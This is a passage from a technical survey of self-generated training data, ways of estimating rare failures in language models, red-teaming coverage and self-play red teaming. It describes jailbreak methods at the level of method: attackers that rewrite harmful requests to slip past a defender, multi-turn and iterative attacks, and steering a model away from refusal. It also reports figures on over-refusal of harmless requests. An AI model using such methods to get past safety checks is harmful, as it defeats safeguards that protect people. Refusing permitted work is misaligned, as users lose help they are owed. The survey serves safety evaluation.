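| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compilation check raised the share of valid programs in the last round's training data from 33.4 to 89.8 percent, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Self-review left the share at 32.0 percent. As training went on, the models gave their own programs higher and higher scores while solving fewer problems. Song and colleagues prove that if a model rates everything it writes equally, its review has no effect on training.

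They conclude that stable training needs outside verification. The proof and the rising self-ratings support their distrust of self-review, but the benchmark scores support it less clearly. Self-review gave the best final result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no check. None of the outside checks tested whether a program solved its problem, so the study shows that weak checks are not enough. The evidence for strong checks comes mainly from reinforcement learning, where verifiers that test the answer raise pass@1 over many rounds of self-generated data.

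In principle, several models can also correct one another's errors. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. After each round they pooled the copies' outputs, shuffled them and divided them among the copies again. A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first two or three rounds, because it had the most real text to learn from at the start. Over ten rounds, four models did best, or sixteen when the experiment used a larger model, OPT-350m. Adding 10 percent real text narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

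Part of this benefit may come from training less. Each of sixteen models trains on only a sixteenth of the generated text per round, so bad text can change it less. Hodel and West accept that this contributes, but report that the amount of data cannot fully explain the result. They generated their text with beam search, as Shumailov and colleagues did. Their runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 showed a similar pattern, so the benefit is less likely to depend on beam search.

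Using several models protects less against collapse if they make the same errors. Models run in vLLM with the same seed draw the same random numbers, so if their vocabularies match, sampling favors the same words at the same positions. Liu and Han trained three models on a common pool of text for three rounds. With a reused seed, two of the three models collapsed, and the share of distinct four-word sequences in the pool fell to 0.45, whereas it stayed at 0.999 with independent seeds.

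## Reading a model's tendencies from its samples

The experiments on repeated training judged models by their samples, and the verdict often depended on how the researchers had drawn them. The same problem arises when nobody trains on the samples and an observer only wants to know how a model tends to behave. If a behavior appears in c of n answers to a query, c/n estimates its elicitation probability, the probability that this query produces this behavior when the model answers it once. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.4 points for a rate of 30 percent measured on 1,000 answers. But the estimate holds for one query, one sampler and one system prompt. A claim about the model in general is an average over many queries,

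P(behavior) = Σₓ π(x) · P(behavior | x)

where π(x) is the share of query x. Someone has to choose those shares.

### Text from almost empty prompts

One way around this choice is to use openings that name no topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 of them, six in each of six styles, one of which consists only of punctuation. Other examples include "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and "This article presents,". Sixteen open models from four families, with 3 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote 16,000 continuations at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16, then labeled the 256,000 texts by topic.

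| Family | Characteristic content | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | algorithm problems, number theory | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | religious texts | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | fiction, psychology, philosophy | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

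These differences are greater between model families than between models in the same family. The 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS had almost the same mix of topics, with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. Given a single text, a simple classifier identified the right family 80 percent of the time and the right model 50 percent of the time. The topic labels were rougher than the percentages suggest, since GPT-OSS-120B and two models from outside the experiment agreed on the topic of only 63 percent of a subset of texts. However, the main contrasts between families were the same with all three models' labels.

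The topics of a model's samples can suggest what it was trained on, but samples alone can't establish it. Kwon and Zou suspect, plausibly, that Qwen trained on many exam questions. One DeepSeek text consisted of a mathematics question marked as coming from a human and a solution marked as coming from "gpt". The model may have memorized a training example, or it may have invented one in a format it had learned.

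About 7 percent of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, ranging from 1.9 percent for DeepSeek to 10.3 percent for Qwen. Kwon and Zou cut off the repetition before labeling but studied it separately. In one Llama text, the repeated phrase contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. An ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to reveal this.

Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the fixed markers and role labels that a chat program puts around a user's message. With the template, a model that receives "Let's think step by step." often asks what the user would like to think about. In a separate test, they asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, the models usually called time a river or a weaver. Without it, they also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Samples without the template therefore show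 tendencies that chat users rarely encounter, so an auditor who wants to know what users will see needs samples with it.

Even these openings influence the result. Two random halves of the openings, with the same styles in each, produced nearly the same topics. The style mattered more. Openings like "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more mathematics and programming. If medicine made up 20 percent of the texts after expository openings and 2 percent after the other five styles, the total would be 5 percent with equal shares of each style. If half of the openings were expository, it would be 11 percent, with no change in the model. Comparisons between families are more reliable than the percentages themselves, since every family got the same openings. A favorite topic is also a poor guide to skill. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law,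 but it isn't necessarily worse at legal questions.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Giving two models the same prompts is especially useful when one is a fine-tuned version of the other, because differences between their samples are then evidence of what the training changed. In 2023, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler proposed a way to find such differences without deciding beforehand what to look for. They worried that a mild bias could grow with each round when AI systems curate training data for themselves or their successors. They proposed sampling from both models, pooling the texts, grouping them by meaning and having another model label each group. If 90 percent of a group labeled "positive statements about geese" came from the fine-tuned model, the training had probably made that model more likely to write positively about geese.

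A group of texts has to be large enough to distinguish a real tendency from chance. If two identical models contribute equal numbers of samples, a group of ten texts has about a 1 percent chance of containing nine or more from the second model. Among a hundred such groups, about one would be expected to show an apparent new tendency in the second model by chance.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that guards against this. It groups the prompts instead of the answers, and both models answer every prompt. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second language model then scores new answers, with their source hidden, by how well they fit the description. A proposed difference counts only if the scores separate the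 two models after a correction for the number of differences tested.

As a check, they gave one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and used prompts unrelated to that persona. They tried 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one confirmed description matched the persona, and on average 65 percent of the prompt groups produced a match. When one answer from the altered copy was paired with one from the original, comparing their scores correctly showed which was which 94 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing.

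The effects of real training are harder to detect. For a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the same figure was 74 percent on the persona prompts, and 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. For a model with a few edited facts, the figure was 63 percent, and 41 differences passed. Pope and colleagues conclude that the method distinguishes large changes from subtle ones. But on a second set of prompts, designed to bring out stereotypes, only 25 of 50 differences passed for the reasoning model and 37 for the edited one. The number of confirmed differences is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model has changed.

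In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original proposal. They had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then used software to group the differences by meaning. They compared this with a method that looks for features in a third model's internal activity as it processes the answers. On 1,000 prompts from real conversations, the two methods worked about equally well. Both detected, for example, that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables far more often than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9 percent of the preview's answers and 0.7 percent of the stable version's.

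They also tested both methods on models with known hidden changes. Both detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice now gave harmful advice, though it did so on only 3.4 percent of the test prompts. Both failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. The methods did find real side effects, shorter and worse answers, but few of the prompts could bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it. Traits passed on through number lists are hard to detect for the same reason. A student model that has picked up a preference for wolves may show it only when someone asks about animals, and more strongly under the system prompt used in training.

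### When samples misstate a known distribution

A few models have public training data, so researchers can compare their continuations with the real ones. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo the first few words of passages from their training data. They measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable continuations, after accounting for the variety of the openings. For OLMo, this number was 339 in the real text and 297 in untruncated samples at T = 1. It fell to 287 with a top-p of 0.9 and to 219 with greedy decoding. The newer OLMo-3-7B also fell 12 percent short of the real text at T = 1.

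The gap at T = 1 is a little surprising, because standard training penalizes a model for giving low probability to things that occur in the data. Part of the gap may come from the choice of passages. Wu and Farnia took the beginnings of long paragraphs from anywhere in a document, but gave the model only a few tokens, without the text that came before them.

Raising the temperature to about 1.9 gave OLMo's samples the same measured entropy as the training data, but not the same distribution. About 7 percent of the samples fell outside the range of the real continuations. The samples were also less predictable than real text, with an average loss of 4.94 instead of 4.68 under a separate language model.

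Temperature can't change the order of the tokens' probabilities, so it can't correct a model that has the order wrong. For example, suppose the training data contain tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model has learned 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. At T = 1.75, the model's probabilities become 0.63, 0.13 and 0.24. The entropy now matches the data's, at 0.90 nats, but C is still more likely than B.

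Wu and Farnia propose generating ten continuations per opening and reweighting them toward greater variety. Only 2 percent of the reweighted text fell outside the range of the real text. They also count its lower loss of 3.71 as an improvement, but the real text's loss was 4.68, and the high-temperature samples came closer to that. The reweighted text may be better to read, but it is too predictable to be a faithful copy of the data.

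A model's samples can also fail to match a distribution stated in the prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two numbers, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent. Yet it correctly wrote down the 70/30 distribution when asked to do so in a single answer.

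Changing the temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. Turning a difference of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14/log(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5, but the software allows at most 2.

Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It averaged 0.20 for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions, and 0.17 for a version trained further on code without instructions. In OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44.

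Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Jang and colleagues described a person to GPT-4o by six traits, such as age and party, and asked the same question 50 times. For 57 percent of the combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were identical. The six traits fit many people who disagree with one another, though any one of them might answer just as consistently. Across 100 questions, the pooled answers had an error of 0.46 compared with real surveys. Asking the model directly how the population would answer cut the error to 0.22. Neither figure measures whether a model can predict its own behavior, so someone who wants to know how often a model refuses a request still has to sample its answers.

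The error lies in the model's probabilities, so training can reduce it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did this with the model's own samples and a variant of GRPO. No single answer to "flip this coin" is right or wrong, and giving the whole group one shared score would make every advantage zero. They therefore reward each sample by

Aᵢ = 2 · (q(xᵢ) − share of the other samples that equal xᵢ)

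where q(xᵢ) is the stated probability of the outcome xᵢ. If the target is 70/30 and a group of ten contains nine As and one B, each A gets −0.38 and the B gets +0.60.

Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent for a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. After training, it gave 4.1 percent, still about eight times the correct value. The best method without training removed only 19 percent of the error on the test distributions.

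### Rare failures on a fixed prompt

For safety, the most important outputs may be ones that almost never occur. Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same question n times and sees no failure. If the elicitation probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

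A thousand answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million answers without a failure, and a model that gets a million such requests a day would fail about once a day at that rate.

The bound assumes independent samples from the distribution users will face. Answers that share random seeds, as in Liu and Han's experiments, can all miss the same failure. If sampling is truncated, the bound applies only to the truncated sampler. The bound also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

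Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much we can miss by looking at a single answer. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around refusals. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
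| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63 percent of requests to a model that never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, where the false alarm rate can't be much above 2 in 100,000. For the other models, the share of false alarms is unknown.

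### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure with far fewer samples. The idea is to sample from a different model q, the proposal, that fails more often, and then correct for the difference. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of the target model p is

P(failure) = Σₓ p(x) h(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The last expression is an average over samples from q, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the evaluator draws k answers from q, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by k.

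Suppose the target gives a single bad answer, F, with probability 1 in 10,000, and the proposal gives it with probability 0.2. Each F then has weight 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 200 Fs, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 6 percent of that value. A thousand samples from the target would contain no F 90 percent of the time, and it would take 2.5 million samples from the target to match the proposal's precision.

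The method requires a proposal that fails in the same ways as the target. If the target has two bad answers and the proposal makes only one of them common, the proposal does not meet this requirement.

| Bad answer | Target p | Proposal q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| G | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 |

The true failure rate is still 0.0001. But 99 percent of the time, a thousand samples from the proposal contain no G, and the estimate is about 0.00001, ten times too low. This low estimate also looks precise, because the 200 or so Fs all have the same small weight. In the other 1 percent of cases, a G appears and raises the estimate to about 0.009, which is 90 times too high. The average over many attempts is correct, but an evaluator usually makes only one. If the proposal could never produce G, for example because of truncation, even the average would be wrong.

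Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by steering the target model's activations away from refusal. The weight is a product over all tokens, so in a long answer where the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 2 at each of 100 tokens, it can be as extreme as 2¹⁰⁰. To limit this, they blend the steered model's token probabilities with the target's and switch entirely to the target after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't affect the weight. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by a search on a tenth of the requests.

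A thousand samples from this proposal gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for estimating rates of sycophancy and made-up facts on ordinary questions. But the comparison excluded requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no failures. The method can return estimates far below the rates the comparison covered, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, and the experiment could not confirm them. An estimate could also be very low because the proposal missed the main way of failing. Even a correct estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request, and a harmless-looking paraphrase can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

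### Following a trend to the original model

Another method from 2026 also uses a less safe version of the model but needs no weights. It blends the scores that the two models give each token,

z = α · z_original + (1 − α) · z_unsafe

and measures how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of α. Where the rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so the evaluator extends the line to α = 1, the original model. If the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.6 and 1 percent at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1 and should reach 1 in 100,000 at α = 1.

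Researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B and a version with its refusals removed. They chose harmful requests that the original had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method predicted this as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. However, this only tests how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them well while getting the actual rates wrong. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling used the fully unsafe model as the proposal, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

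The line may not stay straight, and small errors grow as it is extended. If the evaluator in the example had seen two compliant answers in 100 at α = 0.7 instead of one, the estimate at α = 1 would have been 16 times higher. Fitting the line to more values of α reduces this error. But if the original model mostly fails in a way that the unsafe version does not, extrapolation will miss those failures, as importance sampling would.

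*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model. The method follows many partial answers at once and regularly shifts effort toward those that seem to be heading for a failure. If it continues one partial answer in ten ways, each continuation carries a tenth of that answer's weight, so the final estimate still reflects the original probabilities. This saves effort only if failures show signs early, because an answer that looks harmless until its last sentence gets no extra samples.

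*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) aims to collect and study rare outputs as well as estimate their probability. Angell and colleagues describe its method as a random walk through possible outputs that favors those a judge scores highly. The experiments measured the readability of children's stories written by a small model, so they don't show how well the method works for dangerous answers.

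All of these methods except the straight-line extrapolation have to find at least one failure to give an estimate above zero. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the research group ARC, describes a model for which this is infeasible. The model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but if we treat the hash as random, we can easily estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

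ARC therefore tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's internal activations. It fitted a simple distribution to the activations on ordinary inputs and calculated how often that distribution would produce the rare output. In tests on models with one to four layers, the method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. It can give an estimate even when no failure has been observed, but only by assuming that parts of the model's internal state vary independently. A model that fails only when several of those parts take particular values at once would break that assumption.

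## Covering the space of inputs and self-play red teaming

An evaluator who knows how often a model fails on one prompt still has to choose which other prompts to try. The coverage of a test set is the share of possible inputs it represents. Nobody will send most possible texts to the model, so any measure of coverage has to weight inputs by some distribution.

To measure how well a test set covers accidental failures, it is natural to weight each kind of query by how often users send it. Suppose a test set includes four kinds of query that make up 50, 30, 15 and 4 percent of what users send. It covers 99 percent of ordinary use, which may be enough for accidental failures but isn't enough for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can send only queries from the remaining 1 percent.

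### Counting categories, clusters and failures

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage with a grid of 14 kinds of harm, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. A language model writes prompts for each of the 420 combinations. Testers need only 84 combinations if they just want every pair of values from different dimensions to occur together at least once. With the same number of prompts, the method uncovered nearly twice as many unsafe answers as an existing fixed dataset, partly because the model writing the prompts could look up recent news. But a full grid only shows that someone tried each combination at least once, and it doesn't cover dimensions its designers left out, such as the language of the query.

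Another approach is to group prompts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports 14 clusters of successful queries against Llama-3-70B in one setting and 24 in a more aggressive one. The aggressive setting produced more successful queries, and its clusters were narrower but covered about the same kinds of harm, so the number of clusters depends partly on the number of samples. A plain count of failures is even easier to inflate, because a thousand rewordings of one attack count as a thousand failures.

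Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to avoid this by looking inside the model. They take a small set of harmful prompts and find the main directions v₁, v₂, … in which the model's activations differ among them. A test prompt x then activates direction j by

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's activation on x and μ is the average over the initial set. They designed the measure so that near-duplicates and harmless prompts add almost nothing. That makes sense for testing jailbreaks, but ordinary questions that happen to produce bad answers get no credit either. A kind of harm missing from the initial set may also have no direction of its own.

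### Why self-written prompts cluster

When a model writes its own test prompts, the prompts follow the model's distribution instead of the users'. Suppose one query in 100 from real users is of a certain kind, but the model writes that kind only once in 100,000 prompts. A set of 10,000 self-written prompts then has a 90 percent chance of containing no examples of it, while a million user queries will contain about 10,000.

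Training can make the clustering worse. Models trained to follow instructions often concentrate on a few answers, such as 42 and 37 when asked for a random number, and they can likewise repeat a few questions when asked for "a difficult question". Rewarding successful attacks narrows the distribution further. Under ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.05, the probability of an attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time grows by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, relative to one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. The second attack becomes much rarer relative to the first, even though both are useful to a tester.

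### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

Even when its queries are representative, a test is usually far smaller than a deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, extrapolate from tests to deployment. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, even when p is far too small for a failure to appear, and study how the largest values of p grow with the number of queries.

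They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On the line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵, the last forecast would have been about 0.011 instead of 0.1, so small errors in the early measurements can change the forecast a lot.

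For the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues computed the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

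Besides the danger from the worst single query, small risks add up across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, at least one failure occurs 63 percent of the time. The method can also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 queries. A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing a key term as a success. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether some query would have a success rate above half.

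These tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. A more serious limit is that the test and deployment queries always came from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a category that reliably causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries misses that category 90 percent of the time, and a line fitted to the other queries gives no basis for predicting those failures.

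Later work has mostly improved other parts of the method. Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities, then used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk of unseen ones. The set contains 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways, and was split at random. Nearly every request therefore appears on both sides of the split, so the test involves new wordings more than new subjects. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to make its worst risk scores easier to forecast. That could help with planning, but the failure rate could still be high.

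### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of queries that lead a model to answer badly but that a small random test would miss. A category is a description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model, trained on real user queries, proposes categories, and another writes realistic queries in each. The target model answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A filter favors queries that don't ask for bad behavior.

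Two methods search for the categories of queries with the worst average scores. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer on each category's average score. It doesn't train the query writer, so the queries stay varied and natural. In the second, a language model looks at the worst queries so far and describes what they have in common as a new category. The search then tries queries from random categories and from simpler versions of the new category, and repeats. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found categories with worse average scores than random search did with the same number of queries, and the second usually found them faster.

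The failures came from harmless prompts. A request for funny names for academic courses for women produced sexist ones, and a question about the disadvantages of Paris produced warnings about "aggressive migrants". Questions about the future of technology were far more likely to yield claims that AI will rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A grid would reveal this pattern only if its designers had combined language, topic and format.

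The search doesn't estimate how often users will meet these failures, which is the product

(share of queries in the category) × (failure rate within it)

A category that contains 1 in 100,000 queries and has a failure rate of 30 percent accounts for 30 failures in ten million queries. The search maximizes only severity within a category, so adding another condition to the category can improve the score while making the category too rare to matter. Training the category writer on real queries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

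### One model as attacker and defender

A search for deliberate attacks has to keep up with the model as developers try to repair it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to detect bad answers. They found tens of thousands of failures, including offensive replies and leaked training data, but did not claim that the method would find every serious one. They kept the target model fixed during the search.

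Self-play red teaming trains the attacker and defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first version June 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles with the same weights, much as one model sets and solves the tasks in Absolute Zero. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request. A harmful rewrite is meant to get past the defender, and a harmless one is meant to look suspicious enough to provoke a refusal. Each role reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only the result.

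A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmful, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. The attacker gets the opposite reward. In the table, both amounts are 1.

| Attacker's prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
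|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +2 | −2 |
| harmful | harmless, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | harmful | −2 | +2 |
| harmless | harmless, no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| harmless | refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmless | harmful | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles get a bonus for using the required format. After each batch, reinforcement learning updates the shared weights on text from both roles, so the attacks and answers are both on-policy self-samples.

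### Results against fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both runs also included ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers to harmless requests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in percent. The first five rows show how often it gave harmful answers to harmful requests, and the last shows how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful.

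| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN, role-play prompts | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

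They report 17.33 percent better robustness than with fixed attacks, which is almost exactly the average of the relative changes on their eleven measures. More than half of that figure comes from one measure, plain requests, where a fall from 0.3 to 0.0 percent counts as a 100 percent improvement. The average improvement on the other ten is 9 percent.

The gains on disguised requests are more convincing. The improvements on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest also appeared in the other four trained models, whereas HarmBench and DAN results were mixed. The plain requests that the attacker rewrote in training came from WildJailbreak, so that test is the closest to the training data. Self-play generated 50 percent more training samples than the fixed set, which could explain part of its advantage.

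Self-play also made the attacks more varied. For comparison, the team trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. The fixed-defender attacker embedded the request in a detailed story 86.3 percent of the time, while no tactic made up more than 29.8 percent of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, 2ᴴ, where H is the entropy of these shares in bits, was 1.9 for the fixed defender and 4.6 for self-play. This supports the idea that a changing defender keeps the attacker from relying on one tactic, though 4.6 is still a small fraction of 35.

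The perplexity results are harder to interpret. The original model's perplexity on self-play attacks was 24.74. The main text compares this with 8.62 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but the appendix gives 8.62 as the figure for attacks by the original, untrained model. If the appendix is right, the numbers don't compare the two training methods. High perplexity can also just mean that a text is incoherent, as in some of the repeated-training experiments.

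More varied attacks did not clearly make the defender safer. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all the methods. Yet on Qwen2.5-14B, without the extra fine-tuning, the versions with and without private reasoning each did better on three of six tests of harmful answers. Private reasoning also changes how the defender answers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. Private reasoning did prevent excessive refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 52.8 percent of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak without it.

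### The equilibrium guarantee

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for any safe answer, including a refusal. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. The attacker could always send that prompt, so the defender's equilibrium reward can be no more than −1. But the defender could raise its reward to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the assumption that the players are at an equilibrium.

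The argument holds if the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers. With random answers, it shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker's best prompt leads to a refusal worth 0, and on some other prompt the defender gives a good answer (+1) 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one (−1) 5 percent of the time. The average reward on that second prompt is 0.9, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the equilibrium can include a 5 percent failure rate on that prompt.

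The rewards in training don't quite match the assumption either. In the table above, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt gets 0, the same as a refusal. For the harmful answer to get a negative reward, the reward for harmlessness has to be larger than the reward for correct refusals.

The proof describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the defender's success rate against its own attacker settled near 100 percent. That is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because other attackers still succeeded. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several conversation turns, broke the trained 14B model on 66 percent of 50 harmful tasks, down from 76 percent for the original. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent.

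The theorem's guarantee depends on a correct judge, because "safe" means only that the judge gives a nonnegative score. If the judge misses a kind of harmful answer, the defender can still give that kind of answer at equilibrium. To test whether the gains depended on WildGuard, the team trained with another judge, Qwen3Guard, but kept WildGuard for evaluations that needed a judge. Eight of eleven measures improved further. The gains therefore probably don't come only from fooling one judge, but this test can't show that either judge is right about every possible answer.

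The proof assumes an attacker that can always send whichever prompt breaks the defender. In practice, the attacker rewrites one of 26,000 requests into a single message, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the original model, so training may never sample the prompts that would break the defender. Sharing weights with the defender can restrict the attacker further. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack 25.3 percent of the time, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role, while the Qwen models refused at most about 0.1 percent of the time. The appendix gives a version of the theorem for an attacker restricted to a set of allowed strategies, but the guarantee then covers only the prompts those strategies can produce.

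### Successors in 2026

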